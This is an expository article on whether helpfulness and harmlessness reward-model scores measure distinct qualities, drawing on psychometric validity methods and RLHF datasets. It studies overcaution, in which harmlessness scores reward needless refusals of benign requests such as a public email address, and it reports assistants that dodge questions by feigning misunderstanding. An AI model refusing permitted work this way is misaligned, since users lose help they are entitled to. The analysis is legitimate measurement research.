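# Discriminant validity between helpfulness and harmlessness reward scores

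## What the two scores are and what would make them distinct

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would favour that response. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on human comparisons of responses, then use that number to train the assistant, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, so they collect separate judgements of the two qualities and use them to train a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Two measures have discriminant validity, a term from psychological testing, when each tracks its own quality closely enough that a researcher can distinguish the two qualities. The worry is that both reward scores mostly reflect something else, above all whether the response is a refusal.

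A user asks an assistant for the local councillor's email address. The request is benign, since councillors publish their addresses so that residents can write to them, but it sounds sensitive because it asks for a named person's contact details. One response gives the address, and another apologises and declines to share personal information. With invented numbers, the helpfulness score might be 2.1 for the answer and −0.4 for the refusal, while the harmlessness score might be −0.7 for the answer and 1.3 for the refusal. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports this pattern for another email request. Its helpfulness model scored the informative response higher, while its harmlessness model scored the refusal higher, apparently because the request resembled a privacy violation.

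This may be a disagreement about harm, if the harmlessness score reflects some real risk in giving out the address. But a score that rises whenever a response refuses would produce the same numbers. The table gives the sign of the score difference, answer minus refusal, that each interpretation predicts.

| Request | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score, if it tracks harm | Harmlessness score, if it tracks refusal |
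|---|---|---|---|
| Benign but sensitive-sounding | positive | near zero | negative |
| Harmful | positive | negative | negative |

The two readings predict the same results on harmful prompts, so telling them apart requires benign prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness models did badly on benign prompts that call for an answer, which makes the refusal reading plausible.

### How training produces a score

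Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and choose one. Call the chosen response y+ and the other y−. To turn such choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes through the remaining steps. Write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), so that the score r_i can be any real number. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i). What remains is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)), which is the logistic function σ applied to the difference r_i − r_j. Training then looks for the network that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of

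−log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)).

The network is usually a pretrained language model with an added linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number.

In the councillor example, the helpfulness scores differ by 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92, so the model predicts that 92% of annotators would call the answer more helpful. The pair adds 0.08 to the loss if the annotator chose the answer and 2.58 if the annotator chose the refusal. The harmlessness scores differ by −2.0, so only 12% of annotators are predicted to call the answer less harmful than the refusal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared predicted with actual choices and found that models trained on helpfulness data alone were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness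 data were slightly under-confident.

So a difference between two scores has a definite meaning. A single score does not. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and define a new score r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, y+) − r′(x, y−) = r(x, y+) + c(x) − r(x, y−) − c(x) = r(x, y+) − r(x, y−).

The constant cancels, so the loss doesn't change. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt are in the same equivalence class and imply the same preferences. Adding 10 to both helpfulness scores in the example gives 12.1 and 9.6, and no comparison of responses to that prompt could show which version is right. Scores of 2.1 for the councillor's address and 1.4 for a recipe also don't show that the address was more helpful. Bai and colleagues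 call raw scores "not directly meaningful" for this sort of reason. When they looked for gender bias, they compared scores for sentences that differed only in a gendered word.

If both scores are low on sensitive-sounding prompts, they will look related in any test that pools prompts, even if they are unrelated among the responses to any one prompt. Some researchers remove this problem by shifting the scores so that they average zero on every prompt, a practice that Rafailov and colleagues describe.

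For most published scores, the constant c(x) added to every score for a prompt x is arbitrary because standard preference datasets compare only responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. If annotators compare a response to prompt x₁ with a response to prompt x₂, the constants contribute c(x₁) − c(x₂) to the score difference and no longer cancel. With enough of these comparisons to link all the prompts, only one overall constant remains arbitrary.

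### Three ways of obtaining the pair

The simplest arrangement is two separate reward models. Bai and colleagues collected the data that many later studies use to train them. In one task, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so training for harmlessness has to reverse their choice. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Because the two sets come from different conversations, a harmlessness model trained on the second set is trained mostly on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and it may learn little about what a harmless answer to an innocent question looks like.

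Tanwar and Atanasova used these data to train 54 reward models. They took two families of language model in three sizes each, and trained each one separately on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons and both, using three random seeds. The separately trained models still overlapped internally. When Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest activation on each kind of data, nearly half of the selected neurons were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of these shared neurons may be active on any text, so the overlap is only weak evidence of a common meaning. It is still a reason not to treat two models built from the same pretrained network as independent instruments.

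In a second arrangement, one model processes the prompt and response, and two reward heads, each a small output layer with its own label, convert the same internal state into a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists separate heads for helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the remedies for reducing every kind of quality to one number. Separate heads keep the labels apart, but both scores still depend on the same internal features, so a feature that stands out strongly in the network, such as an opening apology, can easily influence both.

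*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) again uses two networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, but the cost model has a different loss. Annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model's loss includes the usual comparison term, in which the more harmful response should get the higher cost, and adds −log σ(s · C) for each of the two responses, where C is the response's cost and s is +1 if it was marked unsafe and −1 if it was marked safe.

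The added terms remove the free constant. If a harmless response has a cost of −1, its term contributes 0.31 to the loss. Adding 10 to every cost on that prompt leaves the comparison term unchanged, but this response now has a cost of 9 and contributes 9.0. Zero therefore becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe, which the method needs because it trains the assistant to maximise reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the same pair of scores and aims for formal guarantees that the trained assistant respects the limit. The helpfulness score has no fixed zero, so its prompt constant is still free. Because high cost means high harm, the harmlessness score is *minus* the cost, and using the cost itself would reverse the sign of every correlation.

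In Dai and colleagues' data, both sets of labels cover the same responses, so a difference between the scores cannot come from a difference in prompts, as it can in Bai and colleagues' data. But the same annotators ranked each pair on both qualities, so their judgement of one could have influenced their judgement of the other, even though they were told to treat the two independently.

### Constructs, methods and confounds

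Psychologists have dealt with this kind of difficulty for a century, and their terms apply here. A *construct* is a quality that a score should measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, honesty or, here, harmlessness. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a measure of a construct needs both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs are distinguishable and no more closely related than the constructs themselves.

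Their standard case of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, but between .29 and .48 with the subtests of an ordinary mental alertness test, so the social intelligence test did not measure a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske's other main idea is that every test combines a trait with a method. Some of the variation in its scores comes from the construct, and some, the *method variance*, comes from how the construct was measured. They reprint a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which two different traits measured the same way correlated far more strongly than one trait measured in two ways. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, nearly as high as the ratings' own reliability (the share of a score's variance that repeats when someone repeats the measurement).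 Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The word-association scores were very unreliable, which accounts for part of that low figure, but the contrast is still large. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

Reward models rate responses instead of children, and the method includes the pretrained network, the annotators, the source of the prompts and the loss. A correlation between two heads of one model is like the correlation between two ratings by the same classmates. Either related constructs or a shared method could produce it, which is why Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two constructs, each measured in at least two ways. A second measure of harmlessness might be a reward model with a different base network and different annotators, or direct ratings by people.

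A *shared confound* is a feature outside both constructs that affects both scores, in the same direction or in opposite directions. Response length is an obvious candidate. Refusal is a harder case because declining a harmful request is part of harmlessness. The confound is declining regardless of whether the request is harmful. Campbell and Fiske note that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A score that detected refusals perfectly would suit a tester studying refusal, but it would be a poor measure of harmlessness because it wouldn't distinguish warranted refusals from unwarranted ones.

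Researchers have recently begun to apply this reasoning to machine-learning scores, though mostly to evaluation scores for language models, not to reward models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) treats passes and failures on a safety benchmark as answers to a psychological test. If two models with equal overall refusal ability but different developers pass an item at different rates, something besides that ability affects the result. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) builds a matrix like Campbell and Fiske's from two sets of personality scores for 25 language models. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model, and how much is the instrument?* (2026) reviews five studies of AI preferences that use four families of instrument, and finds that nobody had done the convergent check of comparing one family with another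 on the same models and outcomes.

### Distinct does not mean uncorrelated

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, say that two measures have discriminant validity if the absolute value of their correlation, after correcting for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs. The correlation does not have to be close to zero. Height and weight, for example, are different things but correlate. Helpfulness and harmlessness should also correlate on some sets of prompts. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a full, well-organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. If a set contains many such requests, two valid scores would have a moderate negative correlation.

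The correlation needs to be low in absolute value, so a strong negative correlation is a problem too. If it is near −1, anyone who knows one score can work out the other, and the pair holds hardly more information than a single number. People tend to overlook this because a strong negative correlation looks like the well-known trade-off between being helpful and being safe, and so can be mistaken for a sign that the measures work. A strong positive correlation is easier to recognize as a failure, since the two scores rank responses in the same order. A helpfulness score that falls with every refusal and a harmlessness score that rises with every refusal would have a strong negative correlation, even if neither measured anything about help or harm.

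The two scores can have a correlation of zero even when writing quality affects both. Suppose that refusing lowers the helpfulness score by 2 and raises the harmlessness score by 2, that good writing raises both by 2, and that nothing else affects either. If half the responses refuse, and half of each group are well written, the correlation between the scores is zero. Among the well-written responses alone, it is −1. Campbell and Fiske warned of a similar cancellation, in which a negative relation between traits offsets a positive relation between methods. An observed correlation should therefore be compared with the one expected between helpfulness and harmlessness themselves on the chosen prompts and responses, which depends on what the two words mean.

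## Defining helpfulness and harmlessness and choosing test responses

Testers can't say what correlation to expect between helpfulness and harmlessness scores until they define helpfulness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains its labels with the example of an assistant that gives a user accurate, step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine. The reply counts as helpful, because it is thorough and correct, and also as extremely harmful. Someone who thinks that helping a person means serving their legitimate interests would call the same reply unhelpful. Both are ordinary uses of the word. Under the first definition, perfectly accurate helpfulness and harmlessness scores move in opposite directions on this request, and under the second they move together.

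### Two meanings of helpfulness and three of harmlessness

Helpfulness can mean fulfilling the request as made, so that the best reply to the methamphetamine question is a working recipe. It can also mean serving only legitimate interests, in which case the best reply might be a refusal with advice about addiction.

Harmlessness can mean at least three things. The first is that the response does no harm. Under this definition, if a user asks for a councillor's public email address, giving it and declining to give it are equally harmless. The second is that the assistant refuses when it should and not otherwise, which makes declining the councillor request a mistake. The third is that the assistant refuses at all. Few people would explicitly define harmlessness this way, but a score can end up measuring it if the training data reward refusals and never penalise needless ones.

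The table gives the expected correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores across responses to the same prompt, assuming both scores are perfect and the responses include competent answers and refusals.

| Helpfulness means | Harmlessness means | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| serving the request as made | doing no harm | negative | near zero |
| serving the request as made | refusing when it should | negative | positive |
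| serving the request as made | refusing at all | negative | negative |
| serving legitimate interests | doing no harm | positive | near zero |
| serving legitimate interests | refusing when it should | positive | positive |
| serving legitimate interests | refusing at all | positive | negative |

On a harmful prompt, every definition of harmlessness ranks the refusal above the answer, so the sign of the correlation depends only on the definition of helpfulness. The sign depends only on the definition of harmlessness when the prompt is benign, because both definitions of helpfulness then rank the answer above the refusal. No two rows have the same pair of entries, so a tester could in principle work out from the two correlations which definitions a pair of scores follows, though real scores are noisy and may follow a mixture of definitions.

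The "near zero" entries assume that no response to a benign prompt does any harm. In that case, a perfect harmlessness score would be constant and its correlation with helpfulness would be undefined, but a real score would vary a little by accident, which should give a correlation near zero. On some benign prompts, however, a bad answer does harm. Someone who asks which painkillers are safe to combine could be hurt by a wrong answer, which would also be unhelpful, so the correlation on such prompts should be positive.

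The definitions in some rows make discriminant validity almost impossible. If helpfulness means serving legitimate interests and harmlessness means refusing when it should, an assistant that makes the right decision does well on both and one that makes the wrong decision does badly on both, so the correlation approaches +1 even if the scores are perfect. If helpfulness means serving the request as made and harmlessness means refusing at all, the correlation approaches −1. Retraining the reward models would not help in either case, because the definitions overlap. The top row is the most promising combination because one score measures how well a response does what the user asked, while the other measures whether anyone is worse off because of it.

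### How the Anthropic labels fixed the definitions

In practice, helpfulness and harmlessness mean whatever the annotators had in mind when they chose between responses. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected their comparisons, they did not try to define either quality and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. They judged the workers by the quality of their writing, not by their choices, and later found that researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, a rate they called poor.

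The instructions did shape the labels somewhat. For the helpfulness task, workers read that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse anything highly inappropriate. So the helpfulness label leans towards legitimate interests, at least in extreme cases. Partway through the project, the most active workers also received suggestions. One was to ask for help with tasks that only sound bad, such as turning an angry email full of swear words into a friendly one, so that the data would separate helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely. Another was to treat factual errors on important questions as harmful. Workers already had instructions to reward honesty when judging helpfulness, so accuracy could raise both labels.

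A bigger problem is that each conversation in the harmlessness task, a form of red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its faults), continued from the response the worker had judged more harmful. Conversations tended to get worse from turn to turn, whereas on the helpfulness task they tended to get better. The harmlessness comparisons contain plenty of information about what an assistant shouldn't do, but very little about what a good response to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues thought that something like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. They advised others to collect data in which workers choose the better response.

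Bai and colleagues' own samples show the difference between only refusing a harmful request and also engaging with the person who made it. One test question asked how to poison a girlfriend. LaMDA, an earlier Google system, told the user not to and asked what the problem was. The assistant that Bai and colleagues had trained replied that it was just an automated assistant and could not provide that information.

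Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They took a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations that the workers' choices had marked as the more harmless, and sorted them by hand into three categories. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the harm and gave advice. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been marked as the more harmless only because the alternative was worse.

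These labels may all be right as relative judgements, since nonsense is less harmful than a slur. But they include nearly four cases where an incompetent response wins for every one where a good refusal does, so training on them does little to teach a reward model to distinguish declining a request from failing to understand it.

The audit has weaknesses too. The researchers sorted the conversations themselves, mostly with one person per conversation. When they had 400 conversations sorted a second time, the totals hardly changed (54 acceptable conversations against 60), but agreement on individual conversations was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The acceptable category is also based on the assumption that every red-teaming prompt calls for a refusal, and some clearly don't. For example, one worker asked what the assistant would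 write if it were eating alphabet soup, and a normal answer doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. However, it would take a great many such prompts to change the overall result.

### Labelling the same responses for both qualities

Ji and colleagues define helpfulness as the quality, clarity and relevance of the information, regardless of harm. They count a response as harmless if, taken together with the question, it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. A response that steers a dangerous question somewhere safe can therefore count as harmless. These definitions belong in the top row of the table. Dai and colleagues adopted the same scheme for Safe RLHF.

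In early discussions, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers might struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the separation felt unnatural, so the team wrote two guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidates against an answer key and kept the 70 whose answers matched at least 90% of it. The table shows how often annotators agreed with one another in the two projects.

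| Judgement | Ji and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | – |
| Which response is more helpful | 62.39% | 69.00% |
| Which response is more harmless (or safer) | 60.91% | 66.53% |
| Which response is better overall | – | 61.65% |

Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so none of the ranking figures is high. In Dai and colleagues' column, annotators agreed more often on each separate quality than on a single overall preference. Researchers checking a sample of the work also approved at least 90% of the separate labels, but less than 80% of the overall ones. People apparently judge each quality separately more consistently than they weigh the two against each other.

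Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, not of discriminant validity, because annotators could agree perfectly on both rankings even if the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings were identical. In Ji and colleagues' version, annotators also knew whether each response had been labeled safe or unsafe when they judged its helpfulness.

Pairs of safe responses are also a problem. The harmlessness ranking had to place every safe response above every unsafe one, which settles the mixed pairs. But in Dai and colleagues' first round of data, about 12,800 of 31,300 pairs consisted of two safe responses, and by the third round it was about 27,600 of 33,300. If harmlessness means doing no harm, two safe responses are equally harmless, yet the data still contain a harmlessness preference between them. Annotators may have chosen based on tone, caution, or which response was closer to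 a refusal. A score trained on many such choices could shift from measuring what the top row of the table describes towards measuring what the third row describes.

Letting annotators declare a tie would reduce this risk. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a training method for safe and helpful responses, had three annotators judge 50 pairs and choose the more helpful and, independently, the more harmless response, with ties allowed on both. Their agreement on helpfulness was moderate (kappa = 0.48). Annotators could also rate each response on its own. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators with experience of safety evaluation rated every response for safety and for how well it addressed the prompt. The top safety rating meant no safety concerns, so a harmless answer and a needless refusal could both receive it. Both exercises were small (the second used 30 prompts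 for each model it tested), but either format would suit a validity test better than a forced choice.

Data collected this way still include failed responses. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand labels, and it marked 19% of the harmless conversations in BeaverTails as unhelpful, compared with 44.5% in their hand-sorted sample of the Anthropic data. The 19% is a rough estimate because the classifier was correct only about 79% of the time on that category.

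### Is harmlessness one quality?

The definitions so far treat harmlessness as one construct. But Ji and colleagues divide harm into 14 categories, from animal abuse to terrorism, and a harmlessness score could be accurate for some and inaccurate for others. A low correlation with helpfulness would then be hard to interpret, because the harmlessness score would be an average of several things.

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, a 2026 audit of HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to draw harmful behaviour out of AI models. HarmBench is one of several safety tests used by HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The audit covered the results of 81 models on 398 items. The models passed 67% of the time on HarmBench. On three other HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal of harmful requests, they passed 92% to 94% of the time, which left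 too little variation to analyse.

The method was item response theory, a standard family of models in psychological testing. In the basic version, each AI model i has one ability θ_i, and each item j has a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, which is how sharply the item separates able from less able models. The probability that model i passes item j is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)),

where σ is again the logistic function. If refusing harmful requests is a single disposition, one θ for each AI model should be enough to predict which items it passes. With several dispositions, each AI model needs several θs.

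The researchers hid a fifth of the passes and failures, fitted each version to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five different splits. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the fitted version gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts log-loss back into a typical probability, e^(−log-loss).

| What explains the results | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
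|---|---|---|
| One ability, basic version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

A large part of the improvement over 0.470 comes from a better one-ability model, which gives each item a minimum chance of a pass and reaches 0.322. The main comparison is therefore between that model and the three-ability model, which reaches 0.258 and did better in all five splits. A seven-ability model did slightly better still, but the researchers preferred three abilities because the gain was tiny for the number of extra quantities to estimate.

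The three types are direct harmful requests, requests placed inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Ability on direct requests correlated 0.785 with ability on requests inside a scenario. Ability on copyright requests correlated less with the other two, at 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the AI model memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, assuming two abilities still predicted better than assuming one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. They don't claim this small gain proves there are two separate qualities.

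These data record whether AI models passed or failed tests, as judged by two language models, and contain no reward scores. The copyright result in particular may not carry over to reward models, because a reward model reads a finished response, and whether the assistant had memorised a song should not affect how the lyrics are scored. HarmBench is not enough to conclude that harmlessness scores have three dimensions, but it does make it unsafe to assume they have only one. A tester can check by recording the kind of harm for every harmful prompt and comparing the harmlessness score with human ratings separately for each kind, such as privacy or drugs. If the score matches the ratings for one kind but not another, a single correlation with helpfulness would hide the difference.

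### A crossed test set

The test set should contain harmful and benign prompts, each with good and poor answers and good and poor refusals, which makes eight kinds of case. For example, a benign prompt might ask for a councillor's office email address, and a harmful one might ask for the same councillor's home address in order to frighten them. Helpfulness means serving the request as made, and harmlessness means doing no harm. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 3. The last column shows a score that only detects refusals.

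| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | good answer: the current address | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Benign | poor answer: an out-of-date address in a page of padding | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Benign | good refusal: polite, with a reason | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Benign | poor refusal: a curt stock phrase | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful | good answer: the home address | 3 | 0 | 0 |
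| Harmful | poor answer: only the neighbourhood | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | good refusal: a reason and the complaints procedure | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful | poor refusal: a curt stock phrase | 0 | 3 | 3 |

On the harmful prompt, perfect helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlate at −0.94. Replacing the harmlessness score with the refusal detector gives a correlation of −0.82, and a tester would have trouble telling the two correlations apart in real data. On the benign prompt, the detector still correlates with helpfulness at −0.82, while the perfect harmlessness score doesn't vary.

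Pooling the prompts blurs this contrast. Over all eight cases, the perfect scores correlate −0.55. With three benign prompts for every harmful one, the same scores would correlate −0.36. A single correlation over all the prompts therefore depends partly on the ratio of benign to harmful ones, so the tester should analyze the two kinds separately.

The test depends on including poor versions of the responses. If each prompt had just one answer and one refusal, each score would provide only one difference per prompt, and a helpfulness score that merely penalized refusals would rank every pair correctly. With a poor answer in the set, the helpfulness score also has to rank the current address above the out-of-date one. Poor answers to harmful prompts show whether the harmlessness score responds to the amount of harm or just to the attempt to comply. Good and poor refusals show how much that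 score depends on refusal style, meaning the wording of a refusal rather than the decision to refuse.

Chehbouni and colleagues' audit suggests a ninth kind of response, one that neither answers nor refuses. When a tester asked Bai and colleagues' assistant how to get rid of homeless people, it said it didn't understand the question and asked for clarification. Such failures are so common among the preferred responses in the Anthropic data that a harmlessness score trained on that data may reward them. A test set that leaves them out, or counts them as refusals, can't show whether the score does this.

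It is safer to have one language model write all the test responses and to have people check that each belongs in its cell. Bai and colleagues' reward models scored a confident, subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. A person had written both, and the researchers suspect that the models did badly because their training data contained only machine-written responses. BeaverTails is a convenient source of harmful prompts, since every prompt in its smaller release has at least three different responses. XSTest, which Chehbouni and colleagues also used, has benign prompts that look unsafe and is designed to catch needless refusals. Different people should rate helpfulness and harmlessness, so that one judgement cannot influence the other.

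It is tempting to skip this work and use the two halves of the Anthropic data, with the helpfulness half as the test of helpfulness and the red-teaming half as the test of harmlessness. But no comparison in either half has both labels, and the halves differ in much more than the quality that workers judged:

- **Subject.** Chehbouni and colleagues found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness half, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the other. The only topic in common was the interaction with the assistant itself. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the red-teaming half, "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half.
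- **Annotators.** Bai and colleagues gave a core group of about 30 workers the priority tasks, and gave the wider pool mainly red-teaming.
- **Source of the responses.** After the first round, they collected 74,000 more helpfulness comparisons from improved versions of the assistant, but only 2,000 more red-teaming comparisons.
- **Earlier turns.** By the middle of a red-teaming conversation, the assistant has often said something harmful already.

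A helpfulness model might rank the red-teaming pairs badly because helpfulness and harmlessness are different qualities. It might also do so because it was not trained on attacks, because the annotators had different standards, or because the responses came from a weaker assistant. Only the first explanation bears on discriminant validity, and the two halves give no way to isolate it because, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, trait and method change together. Even a score that only recognised the subject of a conversation would behave differently on the two halves.

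The prompts are still usable. A tester can take prompts from both halves, classify each as harmful or benign by its content (the alphabet soup question counts as benign), generate the full range of responses to each, and collect helpfulness and harmlessness ratings for every response.

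## Computing and interpreting the correlation between the two scores

Once both reward models have scored every response in the test set, a tester can correlate the helpfulness scores with the harmlessness scores. The raw result is nearly useless, because it depends on arbitrary constants in the scores, on noise from training and on how many of the prompts are harmful. A better procedure has four steps:

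1. For each prompt, subtract the average helpfulness score of its responses from each helpfulness score, and do the same for harmlessness.
2. Retrain both reward models with other random seeds, and estimate how reliable the centred scores are.
3. Correlate the centred scores separately for harmful and benign prompts, taking helpfulness from one training run and harmlessness from another.
4. Correct the correlations for unreliability if the reliabilities are high enough, and report them before and after correction, with intervals.

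### Centring within each prompt

Training on comparisons doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and differences in this constant between prompts can reverse a correlation. In the councillor example, the answer scored 2.1 for helpfulness and −0.7 for harmlessness, while the refusal scored −0.4 and 1.3. Suppose both models give the two responses to a second prompt the same scores plus 10. The correlation is −1 within each prompt, because the more helpful response is less harmless, but +0.90 across all four responses.

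Centring fixes this. On both prompts the answer now has +1.25 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness, the refusal has −1.25 and +1.0, and the correlation over the four responses is −1. In general, write h and s for the centred helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The correlation is

r = Σhs / √(Σh² · Σs²),

where the sums run over all responses to all prompts in the group. Averaging a separate correlation for each prompt doesn't work if there are only two responses per prompt, because two points always give +1 or −1.

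The constants also matter in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured what share of the variation in reward scores lies between prompts. On one set of prompts, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models, but effectively zero (−0.01) for human helpfulness ratings. So a third or more of the variation in the models' scores reflected differences between prompts that were absent from the human ratings. On another dataset the human share was 0.26, so differences between prompts are sometimes real, but all 18 scorers tested there had higher shares, from 0.45 to 0.65. The scores also stayed clustered by original prompt when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same instruction. Some of the clustering must therefore come from the responses, perhaps from their subject matter, and centring removes that as well.

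Centring suits a validity test, which compares how the two scores rank responses to the same prompt, because it leaves those rankings unchanged. Centring is less suitable for filtering data. When the researchers in the same paper used reward scores to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts, subtracting each prompt's average score lowered the human ratings of the chosen responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Centring had removed useful information about which prompts had good responses.

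### What a perfect pair of scores would give

Even without noise or arbitrary constants, the correlation depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose each prompt has one answer and one refusal, and a fraction p of the prompts is harmful. A perfect harmlessness score is +1 for refusing a harmful prompt and −1 for answering it. Both responses to a benign prompt score 0 because neither does harm. A helpfulness score that treats answering any request as helpful is +1 for every answer and −1 for every refusal.

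Both scores average zero on every prompt, so the covariance is just the average product of the two. On a harmful prompt, the product is −1 for the answer and −1 for the refusal. On a benign prompt it is 0. The covariance is therefore −p. The variance of the helpfulness score is 1, and the variance of the harmlessness score is p, since its square is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the rest. So

r = −p / √(1 × p) = −√p.

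With a quarter of the prompts harmful, two perfect scores correlate −0.5, and with half of them harmful, −0.71.

If the helpfulness score instead counts only legitimate requests and is 0 for both responses to a harmful prompt, one of the two scores is 0 on every prompt. Every product is then 0, so r = 0 for any p. If refusing a harmful request also counts as helpful and answering it as unhelpful, r = +√p. If we keep the original helpfulness score but replace the harmlessness score with a refusal detector, which gives +1 to every refusal and −1 to every answer, the two scores are exact opposites and r = −1 for any p.

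| Helpfulness counts | Harmlessness score tracks | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | Harmful prompts only | Benign prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any request | harm | −0.50 | −0.71 | −1 | near 0 |
| legitimate requests only | harm | 0 | 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| any request | refusal | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

As in the earlier table of definitions, "near 0" marks cases where one score varies only by accident.

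A pooled correlation does not show whether the harmlessness score tracks harm or refusal. A correlation of −0.5 could come from perfect scores on a prompt set in which a quarter of the prompts are harmful. It could also come from two scores that both detect refusal, with opposite signs, if half the variance of each is random, since that noise would shrink a correlation of −1 to −0.5. Telling harm from refusal again requires benign prompts, where the first and third rows differ.

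Real harmlessness scores probably fall somewhere in between, tracking harm and also rising a bit with any refusal. Suppose the score is +b for refusing a benign prompt and −b for answering it, with b between 0 and 1, and is otherwise perfect. The same calculation gives

r = −(p + (1 − p)b) / √(p + (1 − p)b²).

At p = 0.25, raising b from 0 to 0.3 changes the pooled correlation from −0.50 to −0.84, so a fairly small preference for refusal has a large effect. On benign prompts alone, the correlation is −1 for every b above zero when there is no noise, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences. The tester should therefore also report the gap in harmlessness between refusals and answers on benign prompts, divided by the same gap on harmful prompts. In this example, that ratio is b.

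### Reliability

Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so two scores can look distinct merely because they are noisy. A harmlessness score made of random numbers would be uncorrelated with helpfulness on every set of prompts. A low correlation is therefore evidence of discriminant validity only if both scores are reliable.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define reliability for numbers that come from trained models as the share of the differences between items that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Here the items are responses. Let τ² be the variance, across responses, of the average score each would get over many retrained models, and let σ² be the variance of the noise that changes from seed to seed. The reliability of a score from a single model is

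ρ₁ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Averaging K retrained models divides the noise variance by K, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁).

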